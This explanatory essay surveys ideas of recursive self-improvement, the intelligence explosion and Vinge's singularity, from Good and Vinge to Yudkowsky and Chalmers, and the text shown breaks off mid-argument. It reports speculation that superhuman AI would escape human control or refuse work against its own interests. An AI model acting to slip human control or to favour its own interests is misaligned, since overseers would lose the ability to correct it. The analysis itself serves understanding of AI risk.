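# Recursive self-improvement, the intelligence explosion and Vinge's technological singularity

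## What do recursive self-improvement, intelligence explosion and singularity mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that comes mainly from AI's own work on AI. The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term "technological singularity", often just "the Singularity", in 1993 for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives events and existing models of the future fail. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) puts the three in a causal order, with recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process and the singularity as the supposed end state. Someone can accept the mechanism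 and still doubt that it leads to an explosion, and much of the dispute since the 1960s is about that step.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the British statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

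Good's argument relies heavily on this definition. A machine that outperforms everyone at every intellectual task is also better at building machines than the engineers who built it, so it should be able to build a machine better than itself. That machine should be an even better builder, and so on. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left this repetition implicit. Good also didn't specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on both. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

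Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, which was wrong, but he was more accurate about its design. He expected it to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. He declined to speculate about later machines, since ultraintelligent machines would design them: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge later built his thesis on this unpredictability.

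The word "singularity" has a slightly older and separate history. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir written after the computer pioneer's death, his friend the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue. He was paraphrasing, so it is not certain which of them chose the word, and the sentence does not mention intelligent machines. Vinge (1993) quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge saw the creation of superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity.

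Von Neumann came closer to Good's idea in his work on automata, which he began in the late 1940s. He asked how one machine could build another, and argued that a machine below a certain critical size can only build machines simpler than itself. Above that size it can build more complex ones, and the process can become "explosive". Zhang and colleagues treat this threshold as a forerunner of recursive self-improvement. The ideas are similar, but von Neumann's claim was about the complexity of self-reproducing machines and did not include a forecast of how fast they would improve.

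### Three senses of "singularity"

People who say the singularity is coming may mean quite different things. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that writers kept mixing several theses together, and he tried to separate them.

Vinge's singularity is a limit on prediction. A person would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman intelligence to know what it will do, just as they would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to always predict its next move. Yudkowsky calls this the "event horizon" thesis, after the boundary of a black hole.

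The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" for the outcome of a long acceleration in technology as a whole. He argues that advances in technology speed up further advances, and that trends such as Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) follow curves smooth enough to extend into the future. He therefore predicts a date, 2045, according to the entry on the term at the community site LessWrong.

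In mathematics, a singularity is a property of a formula. Ord uses the word this way, for a model in which some quantity rises without limit as it approaches a finite date. For example, if a quantity doubles in 12 months, then in six, then in three, and each doubling continues to take half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit inside 24 months. The formula gives no value for month 24. Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject expects a real quantity to become infinite; the usual view is that the model stops fitting the world before then.

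These senses conflict. Kurzweil's dates depend on trends that can be extrapolated, while Vinge argues that forecasting breaks down. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts Vinge, because it predicts events beyond the point where he says prediction fails. It also contradicts the strong version of Good's argument, on which progress should depart from the old trend once faster minds take over the research. The mathematical sense doesn't settle the disagreement, since superhuman machines could arrive along a gentle curve with no singularity in it. Usage has since become looser. The philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* that people now often call the intelligence explosion itself "the singularity".

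### Help, full automation and acceleration

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is newer than Good's argument. Cunningham and colleagues could not determine its origin, but they credit Yudkowsky with popularizing it in writings from 2001 and 2008, and think he plausibly coined it. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, gave "recursive self-enhancement" as one of several reasons why AI might quickly pass far beyond the human level. In December 2008 he used "recursive self-improvement" as the title of a blog post. The post went well beyond the literal meaning of the phrase in claiming that a process able to improve other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or shoot upwards (he wrote "FOOM"), with very little chance of anything in between.

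Since then authors have used the term for at least three different claims.

The weakest meaning of recursive self-improvement is that AI helps to build AI, which has been true for years. Ord's examples include the use of AI in 2016 to find better procedures for training neural networks, and in 2022 to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the arithmetic that takes up most of a neural network's running time. Cunningham and colleagues observe that, on a loose enough definition, almost any technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement. Readers of the blog Overcoming Bias raised much the same objection under Yudkowsky's 2008 post, arguing that computers already helped to design the next computers. Yudkowsky replied that an AI rewriting its own basic thinking procedures would be a different kind of feedback loop. He argued that human tools had changed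 enormously while the brain's underlying ways of learning had stayed the same.

A stronger claim is that AI does all the work. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as the stage at which AI, on its own, can improve technology at least as much as human researchers can, at equal cost. Laboratories might still employ people at that stage, because companies could be slow to adopt the systems or regulators could require human staff. Some authors use "recursive self-improvement" only for research that AI has fully taken over.

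The third claim is that progress then speeds up by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI progress keeps getting faster even though outside inputs, such as human researchers and computer chips, stay fixed. Full automation does not guarantee it. If AI systems did all the research but successive generations improved on their predecessors by 40%, 20% and 10%, progress would be slowing. Acceleration does not strictly need full automation either. In Cunningham and colleagues' models, it depends on how strongly a gain in AI capability feeds back into the next gain, and that feedback could in principle be strong enough while people still do part of the work.

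Yudkowsky used compilers to illustrate self-improvement that stops after one step. A compiler translates what programmers write into instructions for the machine, and an optimising compiler also makes the translated program run faster. Engineers can run such a compiler on its own code to get a faster compiler, but a second pass yields nothing more because the new version applies the same optimisations as the old one. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he compared this to buying a single bond, and contrasted it with reinvesting the interest so that it compounds.

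Unlike those who narrow the term, Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, and from gains that explode to gains that fizzle out. This broad usage lets people say that AI is improving AI without first deciding whether the gains will explode. "Intelligence explosion" needs more care, because Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, a far more demanding condition than Good's text contains.

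### How companies train, run and measure a model

The arguments about feedback depend on a few facts about how companies make AI systems. The leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train a network, engineers have it predict each next fragment of a great quantity of text, and repeatedly adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They then train it further by rewarding it for doing tasks well, such as answering questions or fixing faulty software. Once the model is trained, the company can run it, or "do inference" with it, for as many users as its chips allow.

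All of this takes computation, which the field calls *compute*. Training compute is used to produce a model, inference compute to run it, and experimental compute to try out research ideas, most of which never reach a finished product. AI systems that do AI research need inference compute to run and experimental compute to test their ideas, so a company that wants more of this research needs chips as well as capable models.

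*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a new training method gets the same result with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The company can save the money or spend the same budget on a more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700, or one doubling roughly every nine months. This measure is narrow because it tracks only how well a network predicts text, at a level that was impressive in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues say a fuller account would look at what models can do and at larger scales.

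Capability itself is harder to measure, but two measures come up repeatedly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. It uses many tests because any one of them soon becomes too easy to tell the best models apart. The *time horizon*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. The model itself may finish in minutes or take longer than the person would. Its horizon at an 80% success rate will be shorter.

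Cunningham and colleagues use both measures and say that both have flaws. They also separate *narrow* capabilities, meaning skill at improving AI algorithms, from *broad* ones, meaning the many skills that matter in the rest of the economy. AI could improve quickly in narrow capabilities, and so speed up work on AI, without a matching effect on medicine or manufacturing.

### Three kinds of growth

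"Faster and faster" can describe quite different curves. Suppose some measure of AI starts at 10:

| Growth | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Exponential | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Super-exponential | 10 | 20 | 60 | 240 | 1,200 |

Linear growth adds the same amount at each step, here 10, so the percentage gain shrinks from 100% to 25%. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor at each step, here 2, so the percentage gain stays at 100%. In the super-exponential row, the percentage gain rises from 100% to 200%, 300% and 400%. Every number in that row is still finite, and would be even after a thousand steps. Ord stresses that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity at any date.

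In everyday speech, exponential growth counts as acceleration because each step adds more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining only when the percentage growth rate rises as technology improves, with outside inputs held fixed. A company whose models improve faster every year while it also doubles its spending on chips has not shown self-sustaining acceleration, because the extra chips may account for the extra speed.

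The shape of the curve also depends on the measure. If a series of models gains the same number of ECI points each year while its time horizon doubles each year, its growth is linear on the index and exponential on the horizon.

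## What did Vinge claim in 1993?

Vinge wrote "The Coming Technological Singularity" for a March 1993 symposium held by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and published a slightly revised version in *Whole Earth Review* that winter. He opens by predicting that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. He then explains what the Singularity is and why it should come quickly, says he doesn't think anyone could avoid it, considers ways of reaching it other than AI, and ends by imagining the best outcome people could hope for.

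### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Good wrote about machines. Vinge lists four ways in which something more intelligent than a person might appear:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman.
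- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself.

Vinge takes the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since if one failed, the others would remain open. But he says the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and in a 2013 reprint he added that the biological route does too, indirectly. A long halt in hardware progress would therefore set back all four.

He called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" (IA), and thought it very likely a much easier route than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in people. Extending a working mind, he argued, ought to be easier than first finding out what a mind is and then building a machine to match it. He also thought IA was already happening without much notice. For example, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any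 written intelligence test.

His suggested projects include chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, interfaces that free users from sitting at a desk, and software that makes a group more effective than its members. He expected the Internet to advance fastest. He estimates that a direct link to the brain carrying even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise have to pick words from menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would need to place an enormous web of electrodes precisely, and scientists would need to know the fine structure of the visual system.

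Some of this is now ordinary, since billions of people carry a networked computer in their pocket. By 2026, however, AI has advanced much further than brain implants or biological enhancement, and by a method that Vinge's comparison left out. He assumed that engineers would have to understand human beings before they could build a machine to match them, but training a neural network does not require a theory of the mind. A weaker form of his argument still holds. People wrote most of the text that today's networks learn from, so the networks start from the products of human thought, much as he expected IA to start from human thinkers.

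Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would also be safer, but he admits in the essay that he could not show this. Amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and human beings carry millions of years of evolved aggression that a machine designed from scratch might lack. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, responded to this objection by proposing to encourage public research on IA, so that it does not remain a military secret, and to let as many people as possible benefit from it. He still saw one advantage in IA, that it might let human researchers keep up with events during the transition and keep some control over them.

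### Why faster minds would speed up progress

Vinge bases his argument for speed on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work. He describes the world as acting "as its own simulator", because variants are tested by whether they survive. If winters grow colder for a species of grazing animal, those with thicker coats survive more often, and over many generations the herd becomes shaggier. A person who faces the same winter can imagine the cold, compare a coat with a hut, and sew the coat that week, without anyone freezing to test the options. Vinge estimates that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run such tests in their heads. Machines that ran them at much higher speeds would, he argues, open a period as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

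Vinge sees no reason why the progress such machines drive would not include creating still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He states the repetition that Good left implicit and adds that each round should take less time than the last. He gives no numbers for this and no mechanism beyond a comparison with evolution. He expects that developments people had thought were a million years away will probably happen within the next century, and he mentions a Greg Bear story in which the major changes take hours.

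The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Vinge draws from it. People outpaced natural selection by switching to a different method, testing ideas in their imagination rather than through deaths, whereas a faster computer may only run the same kind of test more often. An imagined test is also only as good as the knowledge behind it. Someone sewing a coat already knows what cold does to the body, but a chemist with a new drug may not know whether it is poisonous until someone tries it. Vinge wrote that he had only analogies for what would happen in the first month or two after the Singularity, and the one he gave was the rise of humankind.

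Fast progress alone would not satisfy his definition. Without superhuman intellect, he thought, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", because inventions would pile up faster than human minds could use them. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) later illustrated this with a joke he called Edelson's Law, that the number of important insights nobody is having grows exponentially.

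This was also how Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, and he held to it in a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. Broderick (2012) complains that writers, including Chalmers, often deny Vinge due priority by citing Ulam's memory of his conversation with von Neumann. Broderick has a point, though Good had already described superhuman minds in 1965. Vinge joined Good's mechanism to the idea of a break in human affairs and made the greater intelligence the cause of the break.

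Vinge also rejected Good's hope that the machine would be docile, arguing that it would no more be a tool of people than people are tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He thought human extinction was possible, and that there might be worse outcomes. Superhuman entities might still need minds of roughly human ability for routine work, and might make them so single-mindedly devoted to their task that people today would consider them mad. For comfort, Vinge turned to Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", roughly that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He liked the rule but found it hard to explain how a superior being would gain by following it. He couldn't find where Good had published it, and used his bibliography to ask readers for help.

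### The signs he expected beforehand

Vinge expected symptoms of the singularity to appear before it happened. One was automation that replaced "higher and higher level jobs". By 1993, programs for algebra and computer-aided design had already taken over much of the drudgery. He thought that an ever smaller elite would do the truly productive work, until the old predictions of "true technological unemployment" came true. Vinge (2008), in *Signs of the singularity*, published in *IEEE Spectrum*, described this process with an image from the economist Robin Hanson. The tasks that only people could do were once a continent, but by the end of the twentieth century the rising water of automation had reduced it to an archipelago. Vinge asked whether any of the remaining tasks was safe from automation.

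Language models now write software, translate documents and answer exam questions, all of which required trained people in 1993. As of October 2026, the mass unemployment that Vinge treated as a sign of the Singularity has not followed. Even if it did, it would be weak evidence for the Singularity, because machines could take over a great deal of skilled work without ever starting to design better machines at an accelerating pace.

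He also expected ideas to spread ever faster, so that even the most radical would soon become commonplace. He recalled that when he began writing, new ideas took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months. He acknowledged that he might be losing his imagination with age. The revised text, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, keeps the prediction but omits the eighteen-month figure.

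It is hard to measure how fast ideas spread in general, but the spread of the singularity is documented. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* quotes Vinge's own use of the word in 1983, a 1989 short story in which it still had to be explained, and a 1994 magazine that mocked believers as if they had caught an illness. *IEEE Spectrum* gave the subject a special issue in 2008, and the *New Yorker* mentioned it in a 2011 article about machines that beat people at games. The idea took about a quarter of a century to spread this far, much longer than eighteen months. But Vinge had also written that the notion would loom larger "till the notion becomes a commonplace", and that has happened.

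Another of his signs came from his own trade. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to get the technology right, felt they could no longer see past the near future. He expected people in other creative fields to have the same difficulty, but his only evidence was that comic-book writers had begun to worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. It is hard to say what would count as evidence against this sign.

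Vinge thought the start of the singularity would probably surprise everyone, perhaps even the researchers. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". The joke fits neural networks, which are trained by adjusting their parameters, but Vinge was not forecasting the method.

### A world without the Singularity

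Vinge also tried to imagine what people would see if the Singularity were not going to happen. One possibility was that thinking machines are impossible, and he cited two arguments against "the practicality of machine sapience" that he called widely respected. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can calculate, and the philosopher John Searle had argued that a program can handle symbols correctly without understanding them.

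Searle's and Penrose's arguments threaten Vinge's thesis to different degrees. Searle's argument concerns understanding. A machine that designed better machines without understanding anything would still fit Good's definition, and it could still surpass people. Penrose does argue for a limit on what computers can do, and he suspected that the brain relies on undiscovered quantum physics. In a 1995 reply that appears in *Excerpts from The Spike*, from Damien Broderick's book on the Singularity, Vinge said that if Penrose's neurons contain nothing mystical, engineers can learn to copy them. That might take extra decades, but he then asked what people would build five months later, and what the machine would build five months after that. If engineers really can reproduce the physics, Penrose's argument would delay the Singularity rather than rule it out.

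His other possibility was that computers were much further behind the brain than they looked. He described the range of opinion at an August 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's raw power. Most expected hardware to catch up in ten to forty years. A few suspected that single neurons do far more computing than biologists generally believe, in which case the gap might be a factor of 10 billion.

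A gap of that size alone would not prevent the Singularity. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 1,000 in about 20 years and 10 billion in about 66, so even the most pessimistic estimate would put the crossing near 2060. Vinge's scenario therefore also requires hardware progress to stop. He supposed that chips would become too complicated to design, that engineers would fail to automate the design work, and that the performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful hardware and superb digital sound, but nothing would ever have "woken up". They would probably see this as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted much the same in 1969, though Vinge notes that Stent named greater-than-human intelligence as something that would upset his forecast.

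Hardware performance did not level off on that schedule. Processor clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept improving performance by using many processors at once. In notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) observed that computers had reached a quadrillion operations per second and still seemed to be on the path towards the brain's capacity that the roboticist Hans Moravec had projected. The size of that capacity remains in dispute. In the 2008 special issue, the science journalist John Horgan multiplied a quadrillion synapses by ten signals a second to get 10 quadrillion operations a second. Supercomputers have since passed that figure, but the neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that the true one might be many orders of magnitude higher.

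By 2005 Vinge had moved the likely point of failure from hardware to software. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) proposed "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. If hardware improves from 10 to 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, the logarithm rises from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in what software can do. The rule is half a joke, and testing it would require first choosing a measure of effectiveness.

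In his 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, Vinge develops this into a scenario he calls the "Age of Failed Dreams". Nobody works out how to "do the software". Larger and larger projects collapse, customers stop buying hardware that no one can put to use, and Moore's law fails for lack of demand, even though physics would allow more progress. In 2040, elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are still asking where the Singularity is. This chain of failures has not happened so far. AI systems now write code, and AI companies want more advanced chips than they can easily get. But that doesn't show that an intellectual runaway must follow.

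He sketched three long-term futures that could follow the Age of Failed Dreams. In "A Return to MADness", environmental strain pushes nations back towards nuclear confrontation and a war ends civilisation. In "The Golden Age", the population falls peacefully and living standards rise everywhere. "The Wheel of Time" is a repeating cycle of disasters and recoveries. The Long Now Foundation's summary says Vinge thought this last future the most probable, but in his own notes he says only that it is much more plausible than The Golden Age. He also reminds anyone reading the talk out of context that he still regards the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

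### Before and after the essay

The idea was about a decade old when Vinge gave his NASA talk, and its roots in his fiction go back further. In his story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), an experiment raises a chimpanzee to human intelligence. He then tried to sell a story about a superintelligent human. According to the blog Ramshackle Vampire (2012), the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot write convincingly about a mind better than their own, and Vinge later extended this point from characters to whole societies.

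Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He used it in print a few months later, in a one-page opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. There he predicted that once people created intelligences greater than their own, history would reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that a writer who wanted to set an understandable story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between to hold progress back. The *Omni* piece already included the cause of the singularity and the barrier to understanding what lies beyond it. The 1993 essay added the routes to greater-than-human intelligence, the comparison with evolution and the shrinking time scale.

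Vinge's *Omni* piece appeared in January 1983. He lists it under that date in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* reproduces the original page with the same date. *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, on the History of Information website, wrongly dates it to January 1993, the year of the essay.

The novel *Marooned in Realtime* followed in 1986. Fabius Maximus' *The next singularity will change everything* (2019) credits it with introducing the public to the idea, although Vinge's piece in *Omni* had appeared three years earlier. In the novel, technological progress accelerates until its curve is nearly vertical, and then humanity disappears. The book *The Clock of the Long Now* describes the central mystery of Vinge's Realtime stories as what happened to everybody. His characters missed the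 event, so Vinge never has to describe the minds that Campbell had told him he could not write.

Vinge defined the Singularity more carefully in later talks. In both of his 2005 talks, he compared it to a mathematical singularity, meaning a place where some regular pattern breaks down, and added that nothing need become infinite. A model that never reaches infinity is therefore no objection to Vinge's Singularity, though it may be an objection to writers who use the word in its mathematical sense.

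He also distinguished a "soft takeoff", which takes years and whose starting point people might argue about, from a "hard takeoff", which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning. Vinge found reasons for hope in the soft version and very few in the hard one, but he still took the hard version seriously in the 2008 article. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes the passage in which a research group's experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within hours. His grounds were the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the Internet in minutes in 2003, and again the rise of humankind. Neither supports a period of hours very well. The worm copied itself onto existing computers, which is far easier than inventing something better. The human example shows that people change things much faster than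 animals do, but not how long the next such change would take.

The 2008 article lists five routes. The new one is "Digital Gaia", in which the tiny processors in everyday objects form a network so capable that it amounts to a superhuman being. Vinge also stood by his original dates, barring a catastrophe. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived by Elon University, he had called the rise of the human race among the animals the closest parallel to the Singularity. By 2010 he thought the Cambrian explosion, the relatively sudden appearance of many complex forms of life about half a billion years ago, might be closer. In that case, several of his routes would succeed at once and produce many kinds of mind, unless the earliest ones blocked the rest. He also thought that people had not learned any more about life after the Singularity, though they might have learned something about the run-up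 to it.

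## What must be true for smarter machines to set off an explosion?

Good and Vinge both moved quickly from a machine that outperforms its makers to a runaway. Chalmers slowed the argument down in 2010 by writing it as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He sorts machines into three grades. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

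1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on research. Chalmers read "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, which is much looser than Vinge's thirty years. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

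### Reaching the human level and passing it

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, engineers will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and such a simulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. To avoid Searle's objection, he defines intelligence by behaviour alone.

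*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) examines a weakness in the argument from evolution. Intelligent beings can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, so its appearance on Earth is poor evidence that it was easy. Yudkowsky imagines a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, when each lock takes more than five hours on average. The lucky few who open all five will have spent similar amounts of time on each, however hard each one was. Complex cells and multicellular life each took about a billion years to appear, so they may have been steps that required enormous luck. The time between chimpanzee-like ancestors and people is too short to have been such a step. If this selection effect hides a barrier from us, engineers are more likely to hit it well below the human level than just above it.

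The second premise depends on whether engineers will reach AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because parents can't make their children more intelligent by getting better at conceiving them. Copying a brain probably isn't either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. The leading neural networks in 2026 come from machine learning, so this premise is better supported than it was in 2010. An opponent could still argue that human intelligence happens to be near the limit of what is possible, or of what people can build, but there is no obvious reason why it should be.

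### The proportionality thesis

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose the first AI+, AI₁, is 10% more intelligent than its creator. Chalmers assumes that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the *proportionality thesis*. If it holds, AI₁ can build an AI₂ that is 10% more intelligent than itself, AI₂ can do the same for AI₃, and so on. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, the chain reaches it in 49 generations.

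The thesis could fail if each gain is smaller than the last. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares that series with a constant gain and with one that shrinks more slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%). All three start with a system at 100.

| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time | Gain is 10% divided by the generation number |
|---|---|---|---|
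| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 | 119.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 | 133.0 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 | 155.6 |

When the gain halves each time, the machines never get past about 121.4, so there is no explosion even though every machine is more intelligent than its maker. The last column has no ceiling, but it would take more than 600 generations to reach 200, which the first column passes in eight. For an explosion, each machine must improve on the last, and the gains must not shrink too quickly.

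The number of generations also doesn't determine how long the process takes. At two years each, 49 generations take almost a century. Chalmers expects later steps to be faster because the machines will run on faster hardware, and he connects this to the "speed explosion", a separate idea that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. If each generation thinks twice as fast as the one before, each cycle takes half as long, and a series that begins with a two-year cycle fits inside four years. Either explosion could happen without the other. Faster machines need not be more intelligent, but Chalmers notes that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a very large gain in speed would already have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

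His direct evidence for proportionality is thin. He suggests that a 10% gain would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%, and argues that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet could design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes two objections to the Turing example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, it comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many rounds. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

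Both objections are fair, although the proportionality thesis doesn't need to hold forever. Chalmers needs it to hold for only one type of system, and only for the 50 or 100 generations it takes to reach superintelligence. That is still many generations for a claim supported by one historical example. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis, which he considered the key issue.

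### Intelligence of what kind?

A 10% gain in intelligence is only meaningful if intelligence can be measured on a scale. Many psychologists accept a general factor in human intelligence, but others doubt that intelligence is a single thing, and it is even less clear that one scale could cover both people and machines. Whether the gains hold steady or shrink also depends on the scale. If a series of machines scores 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on one measure, each score is ten times the last. On a logarithmic version of that measure, the same machines score 2, 3 and 4, so the gains shrink from 50% to 33%.

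Chalmers therefore restates the argument without intelligence. It needs some ability G, for example skill at programming, such that a system with more of G can create systems with proportionately more of G. It also needs some ability H that people care about, such as skill at science, which rises when G rises far enough. Then G explodes and H explodes with it. He summarises the requirement as self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation, and each part can fail:

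- Structural obstacles prevent G from amplifying itself. Intelligence may have an upper limit, people may not be able to build anything better than themselves, or the gains may diminish.
- Correlation obstacles leave G growing by itself. Programs could become superb at writing programs and no better at making peace.
- Manifestation obstacles stop people or machines from using the abilities they have. Resources may run out, governments may forbid the work, or an AI+ may decide that building a successor is against its own interests.

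Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but thinks an explosion is most likely to be stopped by a lack of motivation or by active prevention. On the correlation between G and H, he argues that a system with G doesn't need to have H itself, as long as it can build systems that do. For example, a brilliant programmer could be good at designing happy machines without being happy.

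The distinction between G and H, which resembles the one between narrow and broad capabilities, has become more important as AI has improved at programming. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a sceptical essay on the blog Technologik, questions G itself. AI systems are especially good where feedback is quick and clear, so they may use existing methods well without being able to invent the new ones that a long series of improvements would need. The essay concedes that a more capable system might invent those methods, as advocates of the explosion would expect, so the abilities of current systems do not settle the question.

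### Yudkowsky on reinvested thought

Yudkowsky starts from the same gap, but asks how much more thinking an AI system gets back if it uses its thinking to get better at thinking. He calls this the return on "cognitive reinvestment". He illustrates it with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron that split a uranium atom led, on average, to *k* further neutrons. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's pile *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

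That pace was gentle because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them, *k* was only 0.9946. Had *k* reached 1.0006 with prompt neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the delay before each return matters as much as its size. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. If the owner can reinvest the hourly gain, the second investment grows more than 6,000-fold in a year. An AI that could improve its own code would therefore do so before waiting years for a chip factory.

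He is careful to say that uranium proves nothing about minds, and uses *k* only to sort the possible outcomes:

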